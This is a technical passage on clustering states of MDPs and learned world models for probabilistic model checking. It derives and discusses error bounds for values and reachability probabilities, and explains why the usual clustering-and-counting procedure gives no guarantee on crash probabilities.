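Much of this theory concerns values rather than probabilities. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The highest value any policy can achieve is $V^*(z)$ from latent state $z$ and $\bar V^*(i)$ from cluster $i$ in the clustered MDP. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

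### When the answers are exact

Bisimulation preserves values as well as probabilities. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that splits the groups in any partition of the states only as far as the condition on transition probabilities requires. If the initial partition groups states with equal labels and rewards, the algorithm produces the coarsest bisimulation. The idea builds on lumpability, an older concept for Markov chains. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes lumpability as a grouping whose clusters again form a Markov process.

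The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The probability of reaching the goal within zero steps is 1 or 0, depending on the label, so it is the same for all members of a cluster. If the best probability within $n$ steps is the same throughout each cluster, then the probability within $n+1$ steps for each action is a weighted sum with one term per cluster. The weights are the next-cluster probabilities, which all members share, so the sum is the same throughout the cluster. Its maximum or minimum over actions is therefore the same too. The same argument works for values. It also covers nested PCTL formulas, because an inner formula is true either for all members of a cluster or for none, so it acts as another label.

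The guarantee covers only the labels and rewards used to form the clusters. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes a grid of ten rows and four columns in which the agent moves left, right or up and earns a reward at the top. The column doesn't affect the reward, so ten clusters, one per row, can replace the 40 positions without loss. But this smaller model cannot be used to compute the probability of reaching the rightmost column, because every cluster contains positions from all four columns.

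### Groupings that preserve only good behaviour

Many groupings preserve less than a bisimulation and still yield the right policy. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five types. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each preserves:

| Type | What all members of a cluster share | Is the clustered MDP's best policy optimal in the original? |
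|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards and next-cluster probabilities | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$ | The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| $Q^*$ | The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| $a^*$ | The best action and its value | Yes |
| $\pi^*$ | The best action | Not always |

Groupings lower in the table can merge more states. In one of Walsh and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid can change its colour for a penalty that depends on its present colour. A $Q^*$ grouping must separate states by colour, because the colour determines the value of that action. An $a^*$ grouping can merge them, because changing colour is never the best action. This makes the model much smaller and preserves the best policy, but the value it gives for the worst policy is no longer correct, because colours with different penalties share a cluster.

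Model checking often concerns information that these groupings discard. Suppose that the only reward is for reaching a goal. The agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5 from both latent states $z_1$ and $z_2$, but otherwise it crashes from $z_1$ and stops safely from $z_2$. A $Q^*$ grouping may merge the two states because their action values are equal, although their crash probabilities are 0.5 and 0. The clustered MDP then assigns the merged state a crash probability between these values. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (Hao, Su and colleagues, 2024) sets out the separate conditions needed for evaluating a given policy.

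### Bounds for approximate groupings

Exact equality is rare for neural networks, so the practical question is how quickly the guarantees weaken. Abel and colleagues prove that if the optimal action values within each cluster differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the clustered MDP's best policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this reaches 100, the largest possible loss, at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. The bound is useful only if action values on a scale of 100 agree to within less than 0.005.

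Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested such groupings on a 626-state version of Taxi, in which the agent carries passengers across a grid, with $\gamma = 0.95$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the bound allows a loss of 16 out of 20, but the policy lost nothing. At slightly larger $\varepsilon$, performance dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task, in which the agent earns no reward once the clusters lose a fact needed to reach the goal.

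They also bound the loss when rewards and transition probabilities are similar within clusters:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma(|S|-1))}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of original states. Even with 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0000005, and with infinitely many latent states the bound is infinite. The number of states appears because the condition limits each next-cluster probability separately, and many small differences can add up. Limiting the total difference instead avoids this problem.

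### Deriving a bound that doesn't grow with the number of states

Let $R(z,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in latent state $z$, and $\bar R(i,a)$ the reward in the clustered MDP. Suppose that for every cluster $i$, every $z$ in it and every action $a$,

$$|R(z,a) - \bar R(i,a)| \le \varepsilon_R, \qquad \sum_j |P(j \mid z,a) - \bar P(j \mid i,a)| \le \varepsilon_P$$

The sum is the L1 distance between the two next-cluster distributions. Let $e$ be the largest difference between $V^*(z)$ and $\bar V^*(i)$ over all latent states and their clusters. For a single $z$ and its cluster, this difference has three possible causes:

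- The immediate rewards differ, which contributes at most $\varepsilon_R$.
- The next latent state's true value differs from its cluster's value. This contributes at most $\gamma e$.
- The next-cluster probabilities differ. This contributes at most $\gamma \varepsilon_P\,\mathrm{span}(\bar V^*)/2$, where the span is the highest cluster value minus the lowest.

The factor of one half arises because the differences in probability add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every cluster value doesn't change the sum of the values weighted by those differences. If that number is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, each resulting value is at most half the span in absolute value.

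Together, $e \le \varepsilon_R + \gamma e + \gamma\varepsilon_P\,\mathrm{span}(\bar V^*)/2$. Solving for $e$ gives

$$|V^*(z) - \bar V^*(i)| \;\le\; \Delta = \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,\mathrm{span}(\bar V^*)/2}{1-\gamma}$$

The same steps with the actions held fixed show that the clustered MDP's best policy has a value within $\Delta$ of $\bar V^*$ when used in the original MDP. The original MDP's optimal value is also within $\Delta$ of $\bar V^*$, so this policy is at most $2\Delta$ below optimal. Cevher's *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* gives the same bound, with the span replaced by its largest possible value.

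For a numerical example, take rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, exact rewards ($\varepsilon_R = 0$) and $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$. The span is at most 100, so

$$\Delta \le \frac{0.99 \times 0.02 \times 50}{0.01} = 99$$

This is almost the entire scale of 100, even though the clustered MDP sends at most 1% of the probability to the wrong clusters at each step. The limit on the policy's loss is 198, which is useless because it exceeds the whole scale. A smaller span reduces $\Delta$, to 9.9 if the cluster values range only from 60 to 70. The span is easy to compute because it depends only on the clustered MDP.

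Part of the problem is that this derivation counts the same 1% again at every step, even after the two models have drifted completely apart. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

and gives 49.7 in the example. They compare two models with the same states, but the result also applies to clusters. If one changes every latent state's rewards and next-cluster probabilities to those of its cluster, the clusters become a bisimulation of the altered model, which differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$.

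No better bound is possible without further information. Lobel and Parr give a system that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is 100. An approximate model that moves to a state without reward with probability 0.01 per step gives a value of 50.3, so an error of 1% per step can almost halve the value.

Many systems will do better than this worst case. For example, errors in rewards and transitions may cancel, because a latent state with a below-average reward may lead to better clusters (*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). But Starre, Loog and Oliehoek warn in their survey, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), that treating such clusters as true Markov states can lead to policies far from optimal. In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018), Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare prove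 that for any non-zero tolerance on rewards and transitions, there is an MDP in which the best policy on the clusters is not optimal in the original.

Unlike a comparison of averages, the condition on $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_P$ covers every latent state in a cluster, so the bound holds whichever of them a policy visits. In the earlier braking example, the condition would fail for the icy state and expose the problem. However, k-means does not compute either number. When the quality of a grouping is unknown, one has to estimate it from data, as *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes.

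### Reachability within a time limit

For reachability, suppose all members of a cluster have the same labels. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between a latent state's next-cluster distribution and that of its cluster, so $\delta = \varepsilon_P/2$ if $\varepsilon_P$ is as small as possible.

Imagine running the original system and the clustered MDP side by side from the same cluster, with the same actions. One can link their random draws so that, while they are in the same cluster, their next clusters agree with probability at least $1-\delta$. They then agree for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. If they do, either both have reached the labelled state or neither has. The two reachability probabilities therefore differ by at most

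$$1 - (1-\delta)^H$$

Lobel and Parr's overlap argument gives the same expression. The bound also holds for `Pmax`, `Pmin` and any other property that depends only on the labels in the first $H$ steps, such as reaching the goal without entering a restricted area.

| Error per step $\delta$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
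| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These errors can occur. If the original never crashes and the clustered MDP crashes with probability 0.01 at every step, their 50-step crash probabilities differ by 0.39, the same as the error in the table. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over 50 steps, $\delta$ must be no more than about 0.0002.

Rare events need even more accuracy, because the bound limits the absolute error. If the checker computes a crash probability of 0.004 and the requirement is below 0.01, an error bound of 0.05 is too large to show whether the requirement is met. Nested formulas can also amplify a small error. If a label inside the query means "the crash probability from this state is below 0.01", a small error near that threshold can flip the label and completely change the final answer.

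### Reachability without a time limit

No function of $\delta$ alone gives a useful bound on unlimited reachability. Take a system that reaches its goal with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It never crashes. If the clustered MDP adds a crash probability of 0.001 per step, goal and crash become equally likely, so the probability of ever crashing rises from 0 to

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.001} = 0.5$$

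Reducing the error in the crash probability per step doesn't help if the probability of reaching the goal per step falls equally. If the true crash probability is 0 but the model sets both probabilities to one in a million, the probability of crashing before reaching the goal still changes from 0 to 0.5. If the system has no goal and runs forever, any positive crash probability per step changes the probability of eventually crashing from 0 to 1.

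The error can be bounded if runs end soon enough. Let $L$ be the average number of steps before the clustered MDP reaches a cluster that decides the outcome, such as Goal or Crash. At each of these steps, the two systems move to different clusters with probability at most $\delta$, so their reachability probabilities differ by at most $\delta L$. For `Pmax` and `Pmin`, $L$ must be the largest average over all policies. In the example, the clustered MDP takes 500 steps on average, so the bound is $0.001 \times 500 = 0.5$, which is exactly the error.

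A model checker can compute $L$ by giving every step a reward of 1. In the earlier example of a robot driving through a narrow passage, the slowest policy takes $1/0.6 + 1/0.62 \approx 3.3$ steps on average. With $\delta = 0.01$, the lowest crash probability could differ from the reported 0.032 by up to 0.033. The true risk might be anywhere from zero to about twice the reported value, even for such a short task.

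Discounted values have a bound without a deadline because discounting acts like a limited lifetime. Lobel and Parr note that one can treat a discount factor $\gamma$ as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the process ends at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the process lasts 100 steps on average. One could discount crashes the same way, but late crashes would then count for less, so the result would no longer be the probability of ever crashing.

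### Clustering by action values

The bounds suggest grouping states by what happens after them rather than by their position in the latent space. In *Solving K-MDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020) study this for conservation problems, where managers need a policy small enough to understand. They look for a smaller MDP, with at most $K$ states, whose best policy loses as little value as possible when applied to the original MDP.

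One algorithm runs k-means++ on vectors of optimal action values, so two states are close if each action has a similar value in both. This method has no bound on the loss. Another algorithm groups states that have the same best action and whose optimal values fall in the same interval of width $d$. It searches for the smallest $d$ that gives at most $K$ groups, and the loss is at most $2dR_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest reward.

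One of their test problems concerns an invasive mosquito in the Torres Strait Islands north of Australia. A version with three islands has 6,097 states and 17 actions. The table shows the loss of value in percent:

| Clusters allowed | k-means++ on action values | Same best action, similar value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,219 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 610 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 102 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 97.8 | no solution |

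Ten clusters are too few to separate all the different best actions, so the interval method finds no solution. A problem about sea otters and abalone was easier to compress, and the interval method reduced its 819 states to ten with a loss below 2.8%. On random MDPs with 1,000 to 5,000 states, the interval method had no measurable loss, and k-means++ lost at most 3.0%. Every state in these MDPs can lead to every other, which probably makes the states easy to group because their futures soon become similar.

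K-means can work well if distances between the vectors reflect the consequences of actions. But the evidence concerns policies, and Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues did not measure whether the smaller MDPs gave correct probabilities. All their methods also require the optimal action values, which means solving the original MDP first. This took about 49 minutes for the mosquito problem. That is acceptable if the aim is a readable policy, but the methods cannot help if the original MDP is too large to solve.

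Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues weight all the states in a cluster equally when they average over them. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, finds advantages in weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run.

### Clustering by predicted rewards

Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, look for clusters that let one predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions. This doesn't require solving the task first. In their Column World, an agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid and earns a reward for entering the rightmost column. The row never affects the reward, so four clusters, one per column, are enough.

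Their algorithm starts with coarse clusters and splits them:

1. Put all states in one cluster.
2. Train a network to predict the next reward for each action, and separate states with different predictions.
3. For each state and action, estimate how often the agent will visit each current cluster in future, with later visits discounted. Separate states for which these estimates differ.
4. Repeat step 3 until the clusters stop changing.

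The estimates in step 3 are known as successor features:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_1 = s,\, a_1 = a\right]$$

Here $\phi(s_t)$ is a vector with a 1 for the current cluster and zeros elsewhere, and the agent follows policy $\pi$ after its first action. In Column World, the number of clusters grows from one to four, one at a time. The user chooses how much predictions may differ within a cluster, but doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.

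For a safety query, one could replace the reward with a signal for entering a crash state. The clusters would then depend on the property being checked, unlike those from k-means on latent vectors. The method is weakest where it relies on the networks' predictions for actions missing from the data. If a network wrongly predicts that such an action is equally safe in two states, the algorithm may merge them.

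Predicting rewards for fixed sequences of actions is also not enough to preserve `Pmax`. Suppose state A leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. In one room only turning left reaches the goal, and in the other only turning right does. State B always leads to a room where either turn succeeds half the time. From either state, every fixed sequence succeeds with probability 0.5. But an agent that can see which room it is in always succeeds from A and succeeds only half the time from B. Lehnert and colleagues' algorithm would separate A from B if it had already put the rooms in different clusters, because A and B would then have different successor features.

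### Clustering only to evaluate a policy

Policy iteration finds an optimal policy by alternating two steps: compute the value of the current policy in every state, then switch to better actions where there are any. Abate, Češka and Kwiatkowska, in *Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes via Quantitative Adaptive Aggregations*, use clusters to speed up the first step but still choose actions for the original states. Their procedure adjusts the clusters as it goes:

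1. Average the rewards and transition probabilities within each cluster under the current policy.
2. Update the cluster values repeatedly, and compute a bound on their error after each update.
3. If the error bound of a cluster exceeds a chosen threshold, split that cluster and start the evaluation again.
4. Once the values settle, copy them to the original states and improve the policy there.

The error bound adds up the mismatches between original states and their clusters in starting values, rewards and the probabilities of moving to each cluster. It weights each probability mismatch by the value of the destination cluster, so a wrong probability of reaching a low-value cluster adds little. The procedure can therefore keep clusters large where errors have little effect. In Abate and colleagues' case study, it was faster than ordinary policy iteration and still met the required precision.

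Other researchers measure similarity with a bisimulation metric for the current policy. In *Trusted Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, Kemertas and Jepson (2022) prove performance bounds for this approach in continuous state spaces. The distances between states change when the policy does, and they bound this change in terms of the change in the policy.

Abate and colleagues can compute their bound because they have the complete transition matrix of a finite MDP and can check every state in a cluster to find the largest mismatch. The states of a world model with real-valued latents can't be checked one by one. One alternative is to train the latent model to keep the mismatches small, as *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) does.

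## Why the usual procedure has no error bound

The bounds on reachability probabilities start from $\delta$, the largest error in any next-cluster distribution. The usual procedure of clustering, counting and checking never measures $\delta$. K-means minimises an average distance, the counts estimate average probabilities, and the model checker treats the resulting table as exact. One can find what a bound would require by splitting the error in the checker's result, relative to the environment itself, into parts.

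### Adding up the errors

Take a policy that chooses actions from the current cluster, and a property that depends only on the first $H$ steps. At some point the environment is in a situation that the encoder maps to latent state $z$ in cluster $i$, and the policy picks action $a$. Four distributions over the next cluster matter:

- $P_{env}$, the true distribution in the environment;
- $P_{wm}$, the world model's prediction from $z$;
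- $\tilde{P}$, the average of $P_{wm}$ over the cluster, which the counts from imagined rollouts approach with unlimited data;
- $\hat{P}$, the distribution in the table that the checker receives.

Writing TV for total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$TV(P_{env}, \hat{P}) \le TV(P_{env}, P_{wm}) + TV(P_{wm}, \tilde{P}) + TV(\tilde{P}, \hat{P})$$

Let $\delta_{model}$, $\delta_{cluster}$ and $\delta_{count}$ be the largest values of the three terms on the right, over all reachable situations and actions.

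To get from one step to $H$ steps, let $q_k$ be the probability of the property if the first $k$ steps follow the environment and the rest follow the clustered MDP. Then $q_0$ is the checker's answer, $q_H$ is the true probability, and

$$|q_H - q_0| \le \sum_{k=1}^{H} |q_k - q_{k-1}|$$

The runs for $q_k$ and $q_{k-1}$ differ only in whether they use $P_{env}$ or $\hat{P}$ to draw the cluster after step $k$, so each term in the sum is at most $\delta_{model} + \delta_{cluster} + \delta_{count}$.

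So far, this assumes correct labels and data for every region. Let $\ell$ be the probability that a run of $H$ steps in the environment passes through a wrongly labelled state, and $u$ the probability that it enters a region without data. The full bound is

$$|p_{env} - p_{cl}| \le H(\delta_{model} + \delta_{cluster} + \delta_{count}) + \ell + u$$

With per-step errors of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.003, the first term reaches 0.5 after 50 steps. The sharper formula $1-(1-\delta)^H$ gives 0.39, which is still too large for most purposes. For `Pmax` and `Pmin`, $\ell$ and $u$ must also be the largest values over all policies.

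| Part | What one would have to know |
|---|---|
| World model against environment | The largest prediction error in any reachable situation |
| Wrong labels | How often runs pass through a mislabelled state |
| Variation inside clusters | The largest difference between a latent state's future and its cluster's average |
| Finite samples | The number of independent visits for each cluster and action |
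| Regions never visited | How often runs enter them |

Counting real rollouts removes $P_{wm}$ from the calculation, but the encoder's errors remain. If the encoder maps two situations with different futures to the same latent state, the difference between those futures becomes part of the variation inside the cluster.

### The world model and the labels

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a latent model trained to predict rewards and values. They used three simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm. In 1,000 test episodes per task, they gave each model the recorded actions and compared its predicted latent states with those inferred from the actual observations. None of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.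 DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were poor after a few steps.

In the cart task, the errors also grew with speed, and predictions from images departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A model with a good average score can therefore still make large errors in fast motion, where a crash may be most likely. The score also measures distance in latent space, while $\delta_{model}$ concerns the probability of landing in the wrong cluster.

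A barrier function certifies that a system stays out of unsafe states. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes conditions under which such a certificate in latent space can carry over to the real system. The latent dynamics must approximately match the true ones, meaning that encoding a situation and predicting the next step gives nearly the same result as acting and then encoding the new situation. Using this result requires a bound on the mismatch, which testing on sampled episodes doesn't provide.

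Planners can tolerate some of this error because they keep observing the real system. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that reaching the goal in a learned model does not guarantee success in reality, and its planner corrects errors by replanning. A model checker computes a probability once, without feedback from the real system.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of label error. If 1% of latent states are crashes, a predictor that never reports a crash is right for 99% of states, but it mislabels a state in every run that crashes. The bound depends on the share of runs that pass through a mislabelled state.

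### Average distance and worst case

A bound on $\delta_{cluster}$ has to hold for every reachable latent state in a cluster, however rare. K-means controls only an average over recorded states. As the comparison with the k-centre objective showed, a few distant states barely affect that average, even though braking could fail from one of them.

The recorded states don't limit the size of a cluster either. Assigning each state to its nearest centre lets the outermost clusters extend to infinity unless the latent space is bounded, so even the largest recorded distance from a state to its centre can be smaller than the cluster's radius.

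Distances become useful if one knows how quickly behaviour changes with position. Suppose that for some constant $L$, any two latent states in the same cluster satisfy

$$TV\big(P(\cdot \mid z, a),\, P(\cdot \mid z', a)\big) \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert$$

If a cluster has diameter $D$, its members' next-cluster distributions lie within $LD$ of each other and of any average of them, so $\delta_{cluster} \le LD$. With $L = 1$, keeping this part of the error below 0.05 over 50 steps requires clusters of diameter at most 0.001.

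The constant $L$ is rarely known for a neural network. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of its layers gives an upper limit on how fast its output can change, but this limit is usually far too high. Measuring the steepest change among sampled pairs gives a value that may be too low. With real rollouts, the constant also depends on the environment, whose equations may be unknown.

For deterministic dynamics, there may be no finite $L$. If two latent states 0.001 apart both move one unit to the right and a cluster border runs between their destinations, their next clusters differ with certainty, although the dynamics are smooth. Making the clusters smaller adds borders and does not solve the problem. Clustering only the recurrent part $h_t$ of a Dreamer model has this problem, because the network computes the next $h_t$ deterministically from the current latent state and action.

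### What a bound looks like when the dynamics are known

Software can compute such a bound if it has the equations of a noisy system. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, present a tool that divides a bounded state space into cells, calculates the transition probabilities and exports the finite model to PRISM. For a system without actions, its basic limit on the error over $N$ steps is

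$$N \times h \times D \times V$$

where $D$ is the largest cell diameter, $V$ is the volume of the state space and $h$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the current state moves. The user can specify the allowed error, and the tool chooses cells small enough to meet it.

FAUST² uses a method that resembles the clustering procedure, but the user supplies the transition probabilities as a formula, so there are no sampling errors or unvisited regions. It also assumes that the density changes smoothly, which excludes deterministic dynamics.

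Even with known equations the bound can be very loose. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, prove a limit of the same form on how much safety a policy can lose when it moves from the finite model to the continuous system. In their experiments, a simulated robot moves for 15 steps in a 10 × 10 area divided into cells of 0.2 × 0.2, with random noise of variance 0.025 in each direction. The cell diameter is 0.28, and the noise gives $h \approx 24$. Ignoring the obstacles, the formula allows a loss of about

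$$15 \times 24 \times 0.28 \times 100 \approx 10{,}000$$

although a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The formula is so pessimistic because it applies the steepest possible change in density to the whole area, while the density actually changes only near the robot. Comparing the distributions directly gives a limit of 0.63 per step, which is far better but still useless over 15 steps. FAUST² can also use a separate constant for each pair of cells and refine the grid where the error is largest.

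### The cost of smaller clusters

Halving the diameter of every cluster requires about $2^d$ times as many clusters in $d$ dimensions. That is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about 4.3 billion times in 32. The data must grow too, since each new cluster needs its own transition counts.

The usual reply is that latent states do not fill the whole space. If they lie near a three-dimensional surface, halving the cluster diameter takes only about eight times as many clusters, even if each vector has hundreds of entries. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* offers some support. In one test, 26 numbers describe a robot's state, two for its position and 24 for range readings that depend on that position. Two latent dimensions were enough to verify about 48% of the latent space. In another test, a finite model of six-dimensional states took over 3,000 seconds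 and established goal reachability only for states already in the goal. A two-dimensional latent version verified the entire space in less time.

If the latent states have a low intrinsic dimension, a manageable number of small clusters can cover them, but this doesn't give a value for $L$. The paper's encoder also had a restricted architecture and special training, which an ordinary world model lacks. A few latent states may lie far from the surface that most of them occupy, and an error bound must either cover these states too or limit how often the system reaches them.

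### How many visits the counts need

Sampling error is the part with the best-developed theory. Suppose an action in a cluster can lead to $m$ possible next clusters, and we observe $n$ independent outcomes. An inequality due to Weissman and colleagues, which *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) uses, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\left(\lVert \hat{P} - P \rVert_1 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^m - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

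To make this chance at most $\alpha$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2^m - 2}{\alpha}$$

With ten possible next clusters, an L1 error of 0.02 and 95% confidence, this gives about 49,600 visits for a single pair of cluster and action. A model with 100 clusters and four actions has 400 such pairs. For all 400 estimates to be this accurate at once with 95% confidence, each pair needs about 79,600 visits, for a total of about 32 million.

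An L1 error of 0.02 is a total variation distance of 0.01, so sampling alone could still contribute 0.39 over 50 steps. Reducing that contribution to 0.05 takes about five million visits per row, before allowing for many rows. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) derives tighter inequalities, but under any inequality, halving the error takes about four times the data.

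In the earlier example of a robot in a narrow passage, the row for driving slowly had 50 tries and four possible next clusters. The inequality allows an L1 error of up to 0.47 for that row. A standard binomial interval for the crash probability alone is narrower, but one crash in 50 tries still gives a range from 0.0005 to 0.11.

### Visits that are not independent

*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states the same type of inequality for independent samples from one fixed distribution. Rollouts rarely provide such samples. If a robot stays in a cluster for 50 steps, its latent state may barely change, and all 50 transitions then reflect the behaviour of one small part of the cluster. A thousand such rollouts give 50,000 visits, but the amount of information may be closer to that of 1,000 independent samples. Using one randomly chosen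 visit per rollout avoids this dependence but discards most of the data.

The inequality also assumes that the possible outcomes were fixed before anyone saw the samples. Fitting the clusters to the same data used to count transitions violates this assumption. K-means places its borders according to the recorded latent states, so the clusters partly reflect chance patterns in the counted transitions. Trying several values of $k$ and keeping the most convincing model makes this worse. One solution is to fit the clusters on some rollouts and count transitions on others.

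Even independent visits only bring $\hat{P}$ closer to $\tilde{P}$, so they leave the variation inside clusters untouched.

### Events and regions missing from the data

If a crash has probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent visits, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 1,000 visits without a crash, a rate of 0.003 per visit is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of a crash within 50 visits is 14%, but the probability computed from the clustered MDP would be zero.

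*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that rare transitions can prevent certification even without clustering. The paper examines whether samples from a finite MDP with a fixed policy can prove that the system reaches its target with probability 1. In its example, a state leads to the target with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise repeats. The system eventually reaches the target if $\varepsilon$ is positive and never does if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The data look the same in both cases until the transition to the target is observed.

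It takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of observing a transition of probability 0.001, and about three million for one of probability 0.000001. Since transition probabilities can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every MDP with the same number of states and actions. Akshay and colleagues prove that certification becomes possible if a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities is known.

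For world models, such a limit is usually unknown or too small to help. DreamerV3, for example, uses 32 latent variables with 32 classes each, so its 1% uniform mixture guarantees each combination a probability of only about $10^{-112}$.

The probability of entering an unvisited region is easier to estimate if the policy stays the same. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next transition is of a new type as the share of recorded transitions whose type occurred exactly once. If 800 of 100,000 recorded transitions are the only examples of their combination of cluster, action and next cluster, that chance is roughly 0.8%. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one new type could be as high as 40%. A direct test with fresh rollouts is simpler. If none of 300 independent rollouts contains a new type of transition, the chance that the next rollout contains one is below 1% with 95%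 confidence.

Both methods can detect only gaps between recorded types of transition. They miss a new latent state inside a familiar cluster unless one also checks its distance from the recorded states. Neither estimate applies to a policy that the checker has just computed, because that policy may steer toward regions the old one avoided.

### Error bars in molecular modelling

Researchers who build Markov state models of molecules often report error bars based on their transition counts. McGibbon and Pande (2015), in *Efficient maximum likelihood parameterization of continuous-time Markov processes*, calculated them for a small protein, using 100 k-means clusters and two long simulations. When they changed the lag time, the estimated relaxation times shifted by much more than the error bars. They concluded that treating the clusters as Markov states caused a larger error than the limited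 number of transitions did. The error bars also don't include uncertainty about how to define the clusters, so McGibbon and Pande advise reading them as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

In *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins*, Kozlowski and Grubmüller (2023) compared several sources of uncertainty using four proteins and more than 100,000 models. The error bars computed from counts captured only a small part of the total uncertainty. Changing the random seed of k-means typically moved the slowest relaxation time by at least as much as these error bars.

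Limited sampling was usually the largest source of uncertainty, by a factor of about five. This includes uncertainty from shapes of the molecule that the simulations never reached, which we cannot detect by counting transitions between known clusters. For three of the proteins, the uncertainty at first grew with more data, because different sets of simulations reached different shapes. In a few of the larger data sets, the choice of the number of clusters contributed the most uncertainty.

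These studies measured relaxation times rather than crash probabilities, and molecules have no policy. But the studies clustered states and counted transitions in the same way, which is good reason to distrust a confidence interval on a clustered MDP that accounts only for uncertainty in the counts.

### Why neither "safe" nor "unsafe" carries over

Formal verification often uses a finite model that deliberately errs in one direction. An over-approximation includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so if no run of the model crashes, the real system can't crash either. An under-approximation includes only things the real system can do, so any crash in the model can also happen in the real system.

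A clustered MDP can both add and omit behaviour, so it is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. Merging states adds behaviour, as in the earlier example where a robot passed through a wall because one cluster covered both sides. The model also omits behaviour, because a transition missing from the data gets probability zero. You can't tell from the checker's output which error affected the answer.

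The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose the table contains the average, 0.2, for the earlier cluster whose two latent states have crash probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The checker's verdict is then "safe" if the risk must be below 0.25, which is wrong for the second state, and "unsafe" if it must be below 0.15, which is wrong for the first.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* avoids false "safe" verdicts by constructing an over-approximation. It enlarges the unsafe regions, shrinks the goal and keeps every transition that may be possible given prediction errors. Verification then sorts the abstract states into those that certainly satisfy the property, those that certainly do not and those for which the answer is unknown. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the dynamics and holds with a stated confidence. The usual clustering procedure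 has no "unknown" category, so it returns a precise probability even where there are too few data to determine the answer.

### Replaying candidate failures

A model without an error bound can still help find failures. The checker can compute the policy with the highest crash probability in the clustered MDP, and one can then run that policy in the environment or a trusted simulator. If it crashes there, the failure is real for that system, even if the clustered MDP was inaccurate.

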